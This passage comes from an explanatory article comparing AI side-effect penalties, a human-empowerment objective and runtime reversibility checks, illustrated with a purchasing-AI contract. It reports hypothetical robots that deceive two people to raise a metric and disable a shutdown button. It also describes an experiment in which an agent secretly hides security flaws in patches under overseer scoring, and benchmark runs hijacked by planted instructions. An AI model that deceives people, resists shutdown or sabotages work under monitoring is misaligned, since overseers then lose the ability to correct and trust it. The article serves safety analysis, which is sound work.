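The formula leaves out immediate reward, so a promise incurs no penalty if the fee is paid on signing. The AI would then sell the lathe promise at any price above zero. Turner credits Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, with the more general concern that the design is safe only if it is safe for the agent to take whatever reward it can get in a single step.

Commenters doubted that the new penalty would restrain an agent properly. One expected it, depending on λ, either to make the agent useless or to leave it free to maximize its reward. Another questioned the premise that an agent has an impact when it becomes more able to get what it wants. An ideal planner in a predictable world foresees every gain before it acts, so its expectations never change and, by that definition, it has no impact. This resembles the escrow case, where the chance to commit already counted as an option.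 Turner granted that the proposal had not been thoroughly validated, and in 2020 gave a 65 percent probability that penalizing an agent's ability at its own task is the better approach for superhuman systems.

Turner has since added a warning that the proposal mistakenly treats a reward function as the agent's goal. In Turner's current view, reward during training mostly strengthens some habits and weakens others. A system trained with an inaction baseline could therefore learn to break promises even if it never reasoned its way to doing so, as the simple learning agents in the Vase gridworld learned to put the vase back.

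Turner thought one of the most important remaining problems was that an agent might try to smooth out every change in its own ability and commit itself to permanent inaction as soon as it could. If the purchasing AI did that after signing the valve order, the contract would still bind the manufacturer, but the AI would no longer inspect the valves or reject a faulty batch.

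## A robot that labels its buttons for a human

RR and AUP penalize commitments because they measure what the robot can still do, and a robot that has bound itself can do less. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) instead propose a robot whose only objective is to increase people's power to attain their goals. By that measure, a binding commitment can be one of the most useful things the robot does.

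### Counting the goals a human can reach

The robot works from a list of possible goals, each a set of outcomes the human might want, and estimates how well the human would do at each one if they pursued it. It doesn't try to find out what the human actually wants.

The calculation begins with the cautious value, Vᵐ(s, g), which is the human's own estimate of the chance of attaining goal g from state s. The human assumes that the robot will take the worst action it has not ruled out. For each action a that the human could take,

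Qᵐ(s, g, a) = min over the robot's remaining actions of E[U(s′, g) + γ · Vᵐ(s′, g)]

where U is 1 if the new state s′ fulfills the goal and 0 otherwise, and γ is the human's discount factor. The robot predicts that the human will mostly choose actions with a high Qᵐ, allowing for habits and mistakes. Vᵐ is the average of Qᵐ over those predicted actions. A commitment shortens the list of remaining actions, so it can improve the worst case but never make it worse.

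The effective value, Vᵉ(s, g), is the robot's estimate of the chance that the human would really attain g. It keeps the human behavior just predicted but replaces the worst case with what the robot actually plans to do. The human's power W is then

X(s) = Σ over goals g of Vᵉ(s, g)^ζ

W(s) = log₂ X(s)

A human who is sure of attaining whichever of k goals they choose has log₂ k bits of power. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favors reliability. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives an X of 2, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in total, gives an X of 1.

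Heitzig and Potham assume the worst case because it gives the robot a reason to make commitments without having to guess the human's goal. They don't claim that people are really so pessimistic about robots.

### Two buttons and two tasks

In this example, a human wants the robot to do either task A or task B and can press one of two buttons. The robot can do A at once, do B at once, or stay uncommitted. It can also bind itself to do A if the human presses button 1 and B if the human presses button 2, or the other way around. The human knows about any commitment. An uncommitted robot can still do either task after the human presses a button.

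Suppose the human is fully rational, ζ is 2 and there is no discounting. If the robot labels the buttons by binding itself, the human presses the right one and can get either task for certain, so X is 2 and the human has 1 bit of power. If the robot simply does A, only a human who wanted A is satisfied, so X is 1 and the human's power is 0.

Suppose the robot stays uncommitted but plans to do A if the human presses button 1 and B if they press button 2, and the human doesn't know this. Whichever button they press, the worst remaining action is the wrong task, so both buttons have a cautious value of 0 and the human might as well choose at random. Each goal has an effective value of 1/2, X is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and power is −1 bit. By this measure, responding to the buttons without explaining the response is worse than ignoring them.

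AUP gives a very different result. We can use two auxiliary goals, one satisfied when A is done and the other when B is done. The no-op is staying uncommitted, which leaves both attainable utilities at 1, so the scale is 2. If the robot labels the buttons, the human's press decides the task. The robot can't control that press, so we treat it as a coin toss, and both utilities fall to 0.5.

| Robot's choice | Chance of A for a human who wants A | Chance of B for a human who wants B | Human's power, in bits | AUP penalty, as a multiple of λ |
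|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the buttons | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Do A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Respond without explaining | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 | 0 until it acts |

The AUP penalty for labelling the buttons equals the penalty for doing A without asking. This holds even if the coin isn't fair. If the robot expects the human to press button 1 with probability p, the two utilities fall by 1 − p and p, which add up to 1. AUP models the human as a source of chance events, and its formula has no term to distinguish a random press from a chosen one.

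If the AUP formula uses the human's options, a two-sided penalty is the same for labelling the buttons as for doing A. With the effective values in the table and the unexplained response as the no-op, labelling the buttons raises both values by 1/2, for a penalty of λ. Doing A raises one value by 1/2 and lowers the other by 1/2, so its penalty is also λ. A decrease-only penalty is 0 for the labels and 0.5λ for doing A. The choice of whose options to count therefore matters only if the measure also stops penalizing gains.

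### Refusals, threats and contracts

Heitzig and Potham (2026) make the same criticism of RR and AUP in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a revised version of the theory. They describe both penalties as measuring what an agent's actions foreclose "from the agent's perspective". Their own metric does better than the penalties on the cases of the refusing purchasing AI and the brine tank, though they do not apply it to either.

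RR and AUP could miss the refusal because they assume the best available policy, whereas the effective value uses the robot's actual plan. If the manager might want to keep or cancel the order, an obedient AI leaves them with 1 bit of power and a refusing AI leaves them with 0.

The brine tank had almost no RR penalty when the neighbor was expected to stay away. The power metric instead depends on what would happen if the neighbor wanted to graze a healthy pasture. Suppose the neighbor has two possible goals, to graze there or to leave the pasture alone. The armed device makes the first goal unattainable, so the neighbor loses 1 bit, however unlikely they were to come.

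With several people, the robot's reward at each step is

−(Σ over humans h of X_h^−ξ)^η

where the 2025 paper sets ξ to 1 and η slightly above 1. This gives extra weight to people with little power. If one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain by another person who already has at least 1 bit can make up for it. An AI with this objective would not arm the brine tank for such a farmer.

But the formula gives the AI's principal no extra weight. Suppose a contract would reduce the manager's attainable goals from four to three and raise the supplier's from two to four. The sum inside the brackets falls from 0.75 to 0.58, so the AI would sign even if the manager gained nothing. The metric also shares RR's weakness of giving little weight to the loss of one goal among many. If the manager can attain 100 goals and a bond removes only the free exit, the manager loses log₂(100/99), or about 0.014 bits.

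### Committing to everything at once

Proposition 1 in the 2025 paper extends the button example to whole policies. It assumes that there is a single human, that the human and the robot always choose what is best by their own measure, and that making a commitment does not in itself affect the human's goals or habits. At the start, the robot can bind itself to any pure policy, a rule that fixes one action for each situation in the rest of the game. According to the proposition, the robot does best to commit to the optimal pure policy right away.

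The proof compares keeping π*, the policy the robot would follow if it made no commitment, private with binding the robot to it. If the human behaved identically in both cases, they would attain every goal equally often. But a bound robot has only one action available in each situation, so the worst case is also what will actually happen. The human can plan around the robot's policy and do at least as well at every goal.

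We think the proof doesn't establish everything in the proposition. The button game is a counterexample to the part about committing to π*. An uncommitted robot does best by choosing A whichever button the human presses, which gives 0 bits instead of −1. Committing to that plan still gives 0 bits, but labelling the buttons gives 1. So the best policy to announce can differ from the best policy to follow in secret.

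The proof also compares matching situations, but a better-informed human may end up in different ones. Suppose a human in a workshop can attain any of four goals, and a one-way door leads to a room where the robot could provide a fifth. A cautious human stays out as long as the robot might refuse. If the robot binds itself to help, the human's power in the workshop rises from 2 bits to 2.32, but a human who then goes through the door can attain only the fifth goal.

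If a robot receives −1/X at each step and discounts the future at 0.99, binding itself to help lowers its total reward when the human has more than about a 0.07 percent chance per step of going through the door. In that case, the robot does better by keeping quiet or binding itself to refuse. So the proposition needs a further assumption, such as that the robot cares only about the human's power in the next state.

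In 2026, Heitzig and Potham restated the result without the worst-case assumption. They assume only that the human gives some probability to every action the robot has not ruled out. This is more realistic, but the result still implies that the robot should commit to π*. The button game remains a counterexample if the human thinks A and B are equally likely after either button.

Both papers acknowledge that a robot usually cannot explain a complicated policy in full. They consider a robot that can label each of its k buttons with one policy. To choose the labels, the robot sorts the human's possible goals into k groups. It then finds a good policy for each group, moves each goal to the group whose policy serves it best, and repeats these two steps. A human whose goal fits none of the groups well would have only poor policies to choose from.

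### If the robot is wrong or the human changes their mind

A robot can commit to a whole policy without taking away the human's control. The policy can include the rule "stop when the manager says stop", and binding the robot to that rule protects the manager's ability to override it. Heitzig and Potham give the robot a reason to include such rules, because it calculates as if the human's goal may change at any time. This answers the worry about changing goals fairly well, provided the new goal is on the robot's list and the robot has not yet done anything irreversible.

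In the button game, a human who changes their mind after pressing is stuck with the task they chose. The robot can reduce this problem by asking for confirmation, and Heitzig and Potham work out how often it should ask. Suppose the human presses the wrong button 10 percent of the time, has a discount factor of 0.99, and must start again if the answers disagree. From their formula, the human's discounted chance of getting the right task is 0.891 with no confirmation, 0.964 with one and 0.958 with two, so the robot asks once. (The 2025 version, which discounted the delay less, had it ask twice.)

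Confirmation catches a manager pressing the wrong button, but it does little for one who confirms the valve order in good faith and only later learns that the valves have the wrong thread. If the AI's model has no state for a wrong thread, its policy has no instruction for one either, and a binding commitment prevents the AI from adding one later.

The robot can also overestimate how well people understand it. With ζ = 2, labelling the buttons beats doing A only if the human gets the intended task more than about 71 percent of the time. If the robot expects 90 percent, it predicts that the human's power will be 0.70 bits. If the true figure is 60 percent, the human's power is −0.47 bits, and picking a task and doing it would have scored better by the robot's own measure. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models of people, which they call "wishful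 thinking", and ask for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

Their main safeguard against such errors is soft maximization. The robot chooses each action with a probability that rises with its score, instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one, in case the metric misses an important aspect of power. But Proposition 1 assumes a robot that always chooses the highest-scoring action. With the parameter values from their experiment, and counting only the power in the next state, a soft maximizer would still label the buttons about 98 percent of the time. The randomness affects whether the robot makes the commitment, but cannot release the robot from a bad one.

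They also suggest including a chance of failure in the robot's model. If the robot expects that it may stop working, it has a reason not to let people become too dependent on it. If it expects that it may become corrupted and start reducing human power, it should plan for that too. This could favor commitments that would restrain the robot if it became corrupted, though the button game and the propositions don't include such failures.

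### What the experiments cover

The 2025 paper includes one experiment, in a gridworld where a locked door separates a human from part of the board. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal and received no reward for any particular one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is good evidence that the objective can produce helpful behavior in a tiny world. But the robot couldn't bind itself, so the experiment doesn't test the prediction about commitments. The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves further tests to a companion paper.

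*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares the metric with an older one, empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions influence future states, whether or not that influence serves any goal. The paper describes a case with four possible goals and a board of seven switches that affect none of them. Over three steps, a robot that lets the human play with the switches gives them 9 bits of empowerment but no chance of attaining any goal. A robot that helps with the goals gives them only 3.7 bits, although the human can then attain all four.

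They also study a case close to mislabelled buttons. One interface gives people what they ask for 90 percent of the time, and another swaps the two outcomes, so nobody gets what they asked for. Because the swap is consistent, an observer could learn as much about people's goals from one interface as from the other. A robot rewarded for making goals easy to infer would therefore have no reason to prefer either. The power metric distinguishes the two, but only if the robot's model of the human and the interface is accurate.

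Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then simulated 50,000 random one-step situations, each with eight actions and five goals, and compared the measures within groups of 50. Empowerment and the ease of inferring goals gave the same best situation in 57.8 percent of groups. The ease of inferring goals and a lower bound calculated from the power metric did so in 41.8 percent. The simulations included neither useless switches nor swapped outcomes, so these measures can disagree considerably even without them.

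Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found in *When Empowerment Disempowers* that assistants trained to increase one human's empowerment can significantly reduce someone else's. A later version, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), describes gridworlds that each contain a user, a bystander and an assistant. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a preprint in which such an assistant reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27 to 56 percent of environments. Heitzig and Potham's formula counts everybody, so it should reduce this problem if the robot's model includes the bystanders.

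### Unwanted behavior in the authors' own examples

Heitzig and Potham describe several ways their robot might act against people's wishes. One involves a game much like Chicken, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each has a 3/4 chance of reaching their goal. If only one cooperates, the defector is certain to succeed and the cooperator has a 1/3 chance. If both defect, each has a 1/6 chance.

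When the two people predict each other correctly, one defects and the other gives way. But if each wrongly believes that the other will defect, both cooperate. With ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and η = 1, the robot's reward is −10 when they have correct beliefs and about −3.6 when they have these false ones. A robot that could influence their beliefs would therefore deceive both. In Chicken, it would persuade each driver that the other had thrown away the steering wheel. Heitzig and Potham suggest an extra penalty for the gap between what people believe about one another and what the robot predicts.

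The robot cannot gain in the same way by faking its own commitments, but only because the model assumes that people know exactly which actions the robot has ruled out. The model therefore leaves out the problem of getting others to believe a real commitment.

In another example, a robot goes through boxes of switches, fewer than half of which have labels a human can read. The robot cannot talk, so it cannot explain the others. It hands over the readable switches and moves on to the next box, because handing over the rest would take time without helping the human. It ends up controlling more of the world than the human does, though it never sought control for itself.

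Finally, the robot may disable the buttons that would stop it. It usually keeps a pause button working but disables a destroy button, because it can help the human again after a pause but not after being destroyed. In a numerical example from Heitzig and Potham, the human has a baseline power of 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot leaves the pause button working only if it expects the human to press it with a probability below about 1/11 at each opportunity, and disables it if it expects more frequent use.

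Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such behavior is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases total human power as they measure it. But the robot decides whether its help is worth more than the right to stop it, and an overconfident robot would decide wrongly when people most needed the button. Nayebi's design ranks deference and a working off-switch above any benefit the agent expects to provide.

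## Reversibility checks on today's tool-using agents

Most agents that businesses use today are language models with tools, which are programs the model can call to send an email, book a flight or move money. Nobody can list every state such an agent might reach, or calculate how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary goals from each one, so RR and AUP can't be used on it in their original form. Researchers have built simpler checks that examine each tool call before it runs.

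Suppose the purchasing AI emails the valve supplier: "We will buy 600 valves at $50 each. This offer is firm until Friday." Suppose also that the offer is legally binding, so the manufacturer owes $30,000 if the supplier accepts in time. The email can't be unsent, and it also creates an obligation. The manager cares far more about the obligation, but a check on tool calls may respond only to the email. None of the works below discusses such an offer, so the verdicts on it come from applying their published rules.

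### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, tells them to take extra care with tool calls whose side effects are "difficult or impossible to reverse", such as sending an email or deleting a file. This instruction covers the offer, but it also covers every other email.

A different passage fits the offer better. OpenAI describes a model that misunderstands a request to clean up a desktop and deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, OpenAI says, the model should consider which actions depend heavily on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions where appropriate. Promising to buy 600 valves depends heavily on such assumptions, unlike thanking someone for a catalogue. But a model can't ask about everything. In an explanation of its approach, OpenAI says that an agent should fill in missing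 details by itself "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". The purchasing AI would have to decide whether a firm deadline is a detail it can fill in or something it should ask about.

In *Claude's Constitution*, an Anthropic document used to train its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith consider a model that negotiates for one person against another person's AI. They want the model to be honest and considerate toward the other party without representing that party's interests. A model that followed this rule would not call an offer firm if it knew that the manufacturer could back out, so the supplier would have some reason to believe the model when it did call an offer firm.

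Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to comply when Anthropic genuinely asks it to pause or stop, partly because this "null action" is rarely harmful. Side-effect penalties rely on much the same assumption when they compare an action with a no-op. That assumption is weaker when an offer is still open. If the AI stops on Thursday, the supplier can still accept on Friday, and the AI won't be running to tell the manager that the company now owes $30,000.

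These documents guide the model's own judgment. A separate program that examines each call can still stop the offer when the model judges badly.

### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint from November, proposes sorting tool calls into five classes by what recovery would take.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside | Act freely |
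| R1, restorable | The agent can restore a recorded earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without explicit approval |

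A registry records a base class for each tool, which reflects the tool's broadest effect. The record can also contain rules that assign a different class depending on a call's arguments. For example, a database tool may get a lower class for a simple query that only reads data. The first matching rule applies, and if none matches, the tool keeps its base class. An unknown tool goes into R4 unless its maker has supplied trusted labels. This step uses no language model, although AI helped draft the registry.

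Whoever deploys the agent can lower the class of some actions. If the system saves a copy of a private file and confirms the copy before the agent edits the file, the edit can count as R1. But nobody can lower the class of a disclosure. Deliberately delivering content to outsiders is R4 even if the sender can delete the message later, because deleting it doesn't make the reader forget. Compensation has its own class, R2. A call with a refund button qualifies only if someone also states what the refund costs and accepts whatever it fails to restore.

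The offer is therefore R4, and the AI would need the manager's approval to send it. The check catches the offer because it is an email. If the offer let the manufacturer cancel for $1,000, the obligation alone would fit R2, since getting out of it would have a known and limited cost. But a tool call takes the class of its worst effect, and the email would still be R4. Because R4 is the highest class, no rule can place a ruinous offer above a harmless email.

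The unreachability penalty failed the Box test for much the same reason. The five classes, like that penalty and unlike RR, focus on whether an earlier state can be restored.

Waghmare and Sufi tested their system on 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. The registry puts 333 of these tools in R0 and 115 in R4, but only 18 in R2. The protocol's own labels indicate whether a tool only reads, can destroy data or affects the outside world. When the researchers translated these labels into classes, 118 of the 481 tools they could compare got a different class from the one in the registry. These 118 included every comparable R2 tool, because the labels cannot express compensation.

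Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 resulting ratings, 75 matched the registry's and 67 were higher. Agreement was lowest for R1 and R2, where it matters most how well an action can be undone. Only one of the 31 tools that the registry had put in R1 stayed there, and only five of the 16 rated tools from R2 did. Because a single coauthor did the review with the AI's suggestions in view, it is weak evidence of which ratings are right, but it shows how much they depend on assumptions about who might observe a change and who could reverse it.

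The largest test replayed 2,158 recorded runs of one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted how often the system would have paused for approval. In 949 of the runs, the benchmark's designers had planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. The researchers could trace 29 successful hijackings to a particular action. A version of the system that also tracks what the agent has already read would have paused at all 29, while a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes would have paused at 18. The tracking version would have paused at the other 11 only because it treats fetching a web page as a possible leak.

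Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the system would have requested approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler rule would have. Of the 770 ordinary runs that succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. The replay cannot show whether people would have read those requests carefully.

### Searching for an undo sequence

A registry records someone's judgment that a call can be undone. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the runtime check closest to the reversibility classes, instead uses a program to search for steps that would undo the call. If the program can't find a good enough sequence, it blocks the call.

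The program relies on a list, written by a human curator, of what can undo each tool. Each entry describes one of five relations, which determines its score:

exact inverse: w

undoes itself under a stated condition: w if the condition holds, otherwise 0

partial compensation: w · (1 − loss)

uses up something irreplaceable: 0

affects something outside the system: 0

Here w is the curator's confidence in the entry, from just above 0 to 1, and loss is the weight given to whatever the compensation fails to restore. At every turn, the program rebuilds a second record of the current state from the database and uses it to check the conditions. It works backward from the most recent call and gives each undo sequence the score of its weakest step. The tested version blocks any call whose best sequence scores below 0.80.

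Outbound messages belong to the last category, so the offer scores 0 and the program blocks it. Here too, the program would block the email regardless of what it promised.

The compensation formula could distinguish a cheap exit from a ruinous one, which RR and AUP couldn't do for the $40,000 and $500,000 bonds. With w at 1, a contract whose cancellation has a loss weight of 0.1 would score 0.9 and pass, while one with a loss weight of 0.4 would score 0.6 and fail. But the curator sets these weights in advance for named kinds of loss, such as "cancellation fee", so a $1,000 fee and a $20,000 fee would get the same weight unless the curator had listed them as different kinds. If the AI makes the contract by email, the score is 0 regardless of the loss weight.

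Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the user for confirmation instead of blocking the call. It skips the question if the user's last three messages contain a word such as "yes", "ok" or "please" without a preceding negation. That rule would treat a manager who had written "please ask them for a price" as having consented to a firm offer. The researchers say they have not validated this method of detecting consent.

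Tests of the blocking version used six language models on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. On the airline tasks, it raised the average scores of the four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered those of the two stronger models by 0.07 and 0.12. On the shop tasks, five of the six models did worse, one by 0.24. In those tasks, it most often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may have every right to request.

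Even the airline gains may not come from the search. In a separate experiment with one of the weaker models, the researchers let the program use only exact inverses. The airline's list had none, so the program blocked nearly every call that would have changed anything. The model's score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 when the program used the full list. The model may have improved because it did less. The scores also measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the program prevented.

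The program doesn't run the undo sequence or fully simulate the state after the call, so it can be wrong about whether the sequence would work. If a curator forgets to list an outside effect, the program can approve an irreversible call.

### Overseers instead of auxiliary goals

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the successor to AUP that uses overseers' scores in place of attainable utilities, compares each action with a cautious default a₀, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. The penalty is

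Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Here qᵢ is the score from overseer i. The agent chooses the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is its own estimate of how good the action is.

After every action, the method adjusts λ by a simple rule:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

The loss ℓ runs from 0 for a harmless outcome to 1 for the worst, α is the average loss the designer will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment to λ. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless outcome lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless outcomes to cancel one loss of 1.

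The paper proves that after n actions, the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

where λ₀ is the starting value of λ, and λ̄ is a value high enough to make the agent always choose the default. The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary has chosen. It assumes a finite number of states and actions, a default that never causes a loss, and at least one overseer who scores each other action differently from the default. If λ̄ is 3 and λ₀ is 0, with α and η as before, the limit is 0.16 after 100 actions and 0.061 after 1,000.

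The basic theorem also assumes that the agent learns the loss immediately. An extension allows reports to arrive up to D actions late, which adds D/n to the limit. Delays matter for contracts because a bad one may look fine for weeks. If reports could take 200 actions to arrive, the limit after 1,000 actions would be 0.261, more than five times the target.

In the main experiment, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. Half the time, the agent had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The least thorough patch was always honest and served as the default. Ten overseers, each a call to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, scored every patch after seeing it and four random files from the project.

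| Target for flawed patches | Flawed patches chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of flawed patches followed the target closely, but at the 5 percent target, the agent solved about half as many issues as it did with no penalty. The experimenters also knew which patches were sabotaged and could report each loss at once, which a company using the method could rarely do.

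A second experiment used text games in which players can gain points by lying, stealing or breaking promises. With a target violation rate of 10 percent, violations in one game fell from 21.5 to 10.9 percent, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. In another, violations fell from 30 to 8.2 percent and the reward from 435 to 332. The paper also compared the method with AUP in a gridworld where the risk of doing harm changed with the seasons. At almost the same violation rate, about 22.5 percent, the reward was 70 with the adjustable λ and 62 with a fixed one.

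This check, unlike the other two, can take the obligation into account, because an overseer can read the email. Suppose one overseer judges whether an action commits the company to something the manager hasn't approved. It gives 10 to asking the manager first (the default), 9 to a thank-you note and 2 to the firm offer, while each of the other overseers gives all three actions the same score. The penalty is 8λ for the offer and λ for the note. Without that overseer, the offer might receive no larger penalty than the note.

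Even with the right overseer, the result depends on when the AI makes the offer. If the AI rates the offer 1 point above waiting, it sends the email whenever λ is below 1/8. A long run of harmless emails can bring λ below that level. In the text games, λ started at 0, so the agent's first choice carried no penalty.

The absolute value can also penalize keeping a promise as much as breaking it. One overseer in the text games scored loyalty and promise-keeping. If it gave 5 to the default, 9 to keeping a difficult promise and 1 to breaking it, it would add 4λ to the penalty in both cases.

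### A thank-you note and a standing order

Suppose the supplier sends a catalogue and the AI replies, "Thank you, it has arrived." The reply can't be unsent, so it falls into R4 in the first system and scores 0 in the second. Both checks rate it the same as the $30,000 offer. Such false alarms waste the manager's time, and a manager who has approved forty thank-you notes may approve the offer without reading it. A list of trusted recipients wouldn't help, because exempting emails to this supplier would let the offer through along with the notes.

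The opposite error occurs when a call is easy to undo but other people have acted on it. Suppose the AI enters a standing instruction in the manufacturer's ordering system to buy 200 valves a month. The AI can delete the instruction with a single call, but the system automatically notifies the supplier, who buys enough steel for half a year.

POLAR treats deleting the instruction as an exact inverse of creating it, so the score can be as high as 1 and the program allows the call. It is less clear which reversibility class the instruction belongs to. R1 requires that no outsider has seen or acted on the change, which would exclude an instruction the supplier knows about. But if a change to a record notifies someone only incidentally, the specification classifies the change by whether the record can be restored. A curator who followed that convention could put the instruction in R1, and the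 system would not require approval. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary between a deliberate disclosure and an incidental notification needs clearer guidance.

Even with better guidance, both checks would judge the call when the AI makes it, before the supplier buys the steel. If the AI later deleted the instruction, that call would also look reversible, because the AI could enter the instruction again. If re-entering it produced a new order number, a curator for POLAR would probably record a partial compensation. In the published tests, the approved compensations scored 0.81 or 0.855, both above the threshold. So the AI could create the commitment and later break it, leaving the supplier with the steel, without either check intervening.

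Some of Waghmare and Sufi's recovery experiments show the same problem on a small scale. In one, an agent created a database table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but also destroyed the other person's row. In another, a colleague edited a file after a copy had been saved in eight cases, and restoring the copy erased the edits in all eight. A guard that first checked for later changes prevented both losses by blocking the undo. The researchers conclude that a test of recovery should check both that the mistake is gone and that later work has survived.

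A guard for the standing order would have to check for the steel, which is not in any database the AI can read. But the guard could require the AI to ask the supplier before deleting the instruction.
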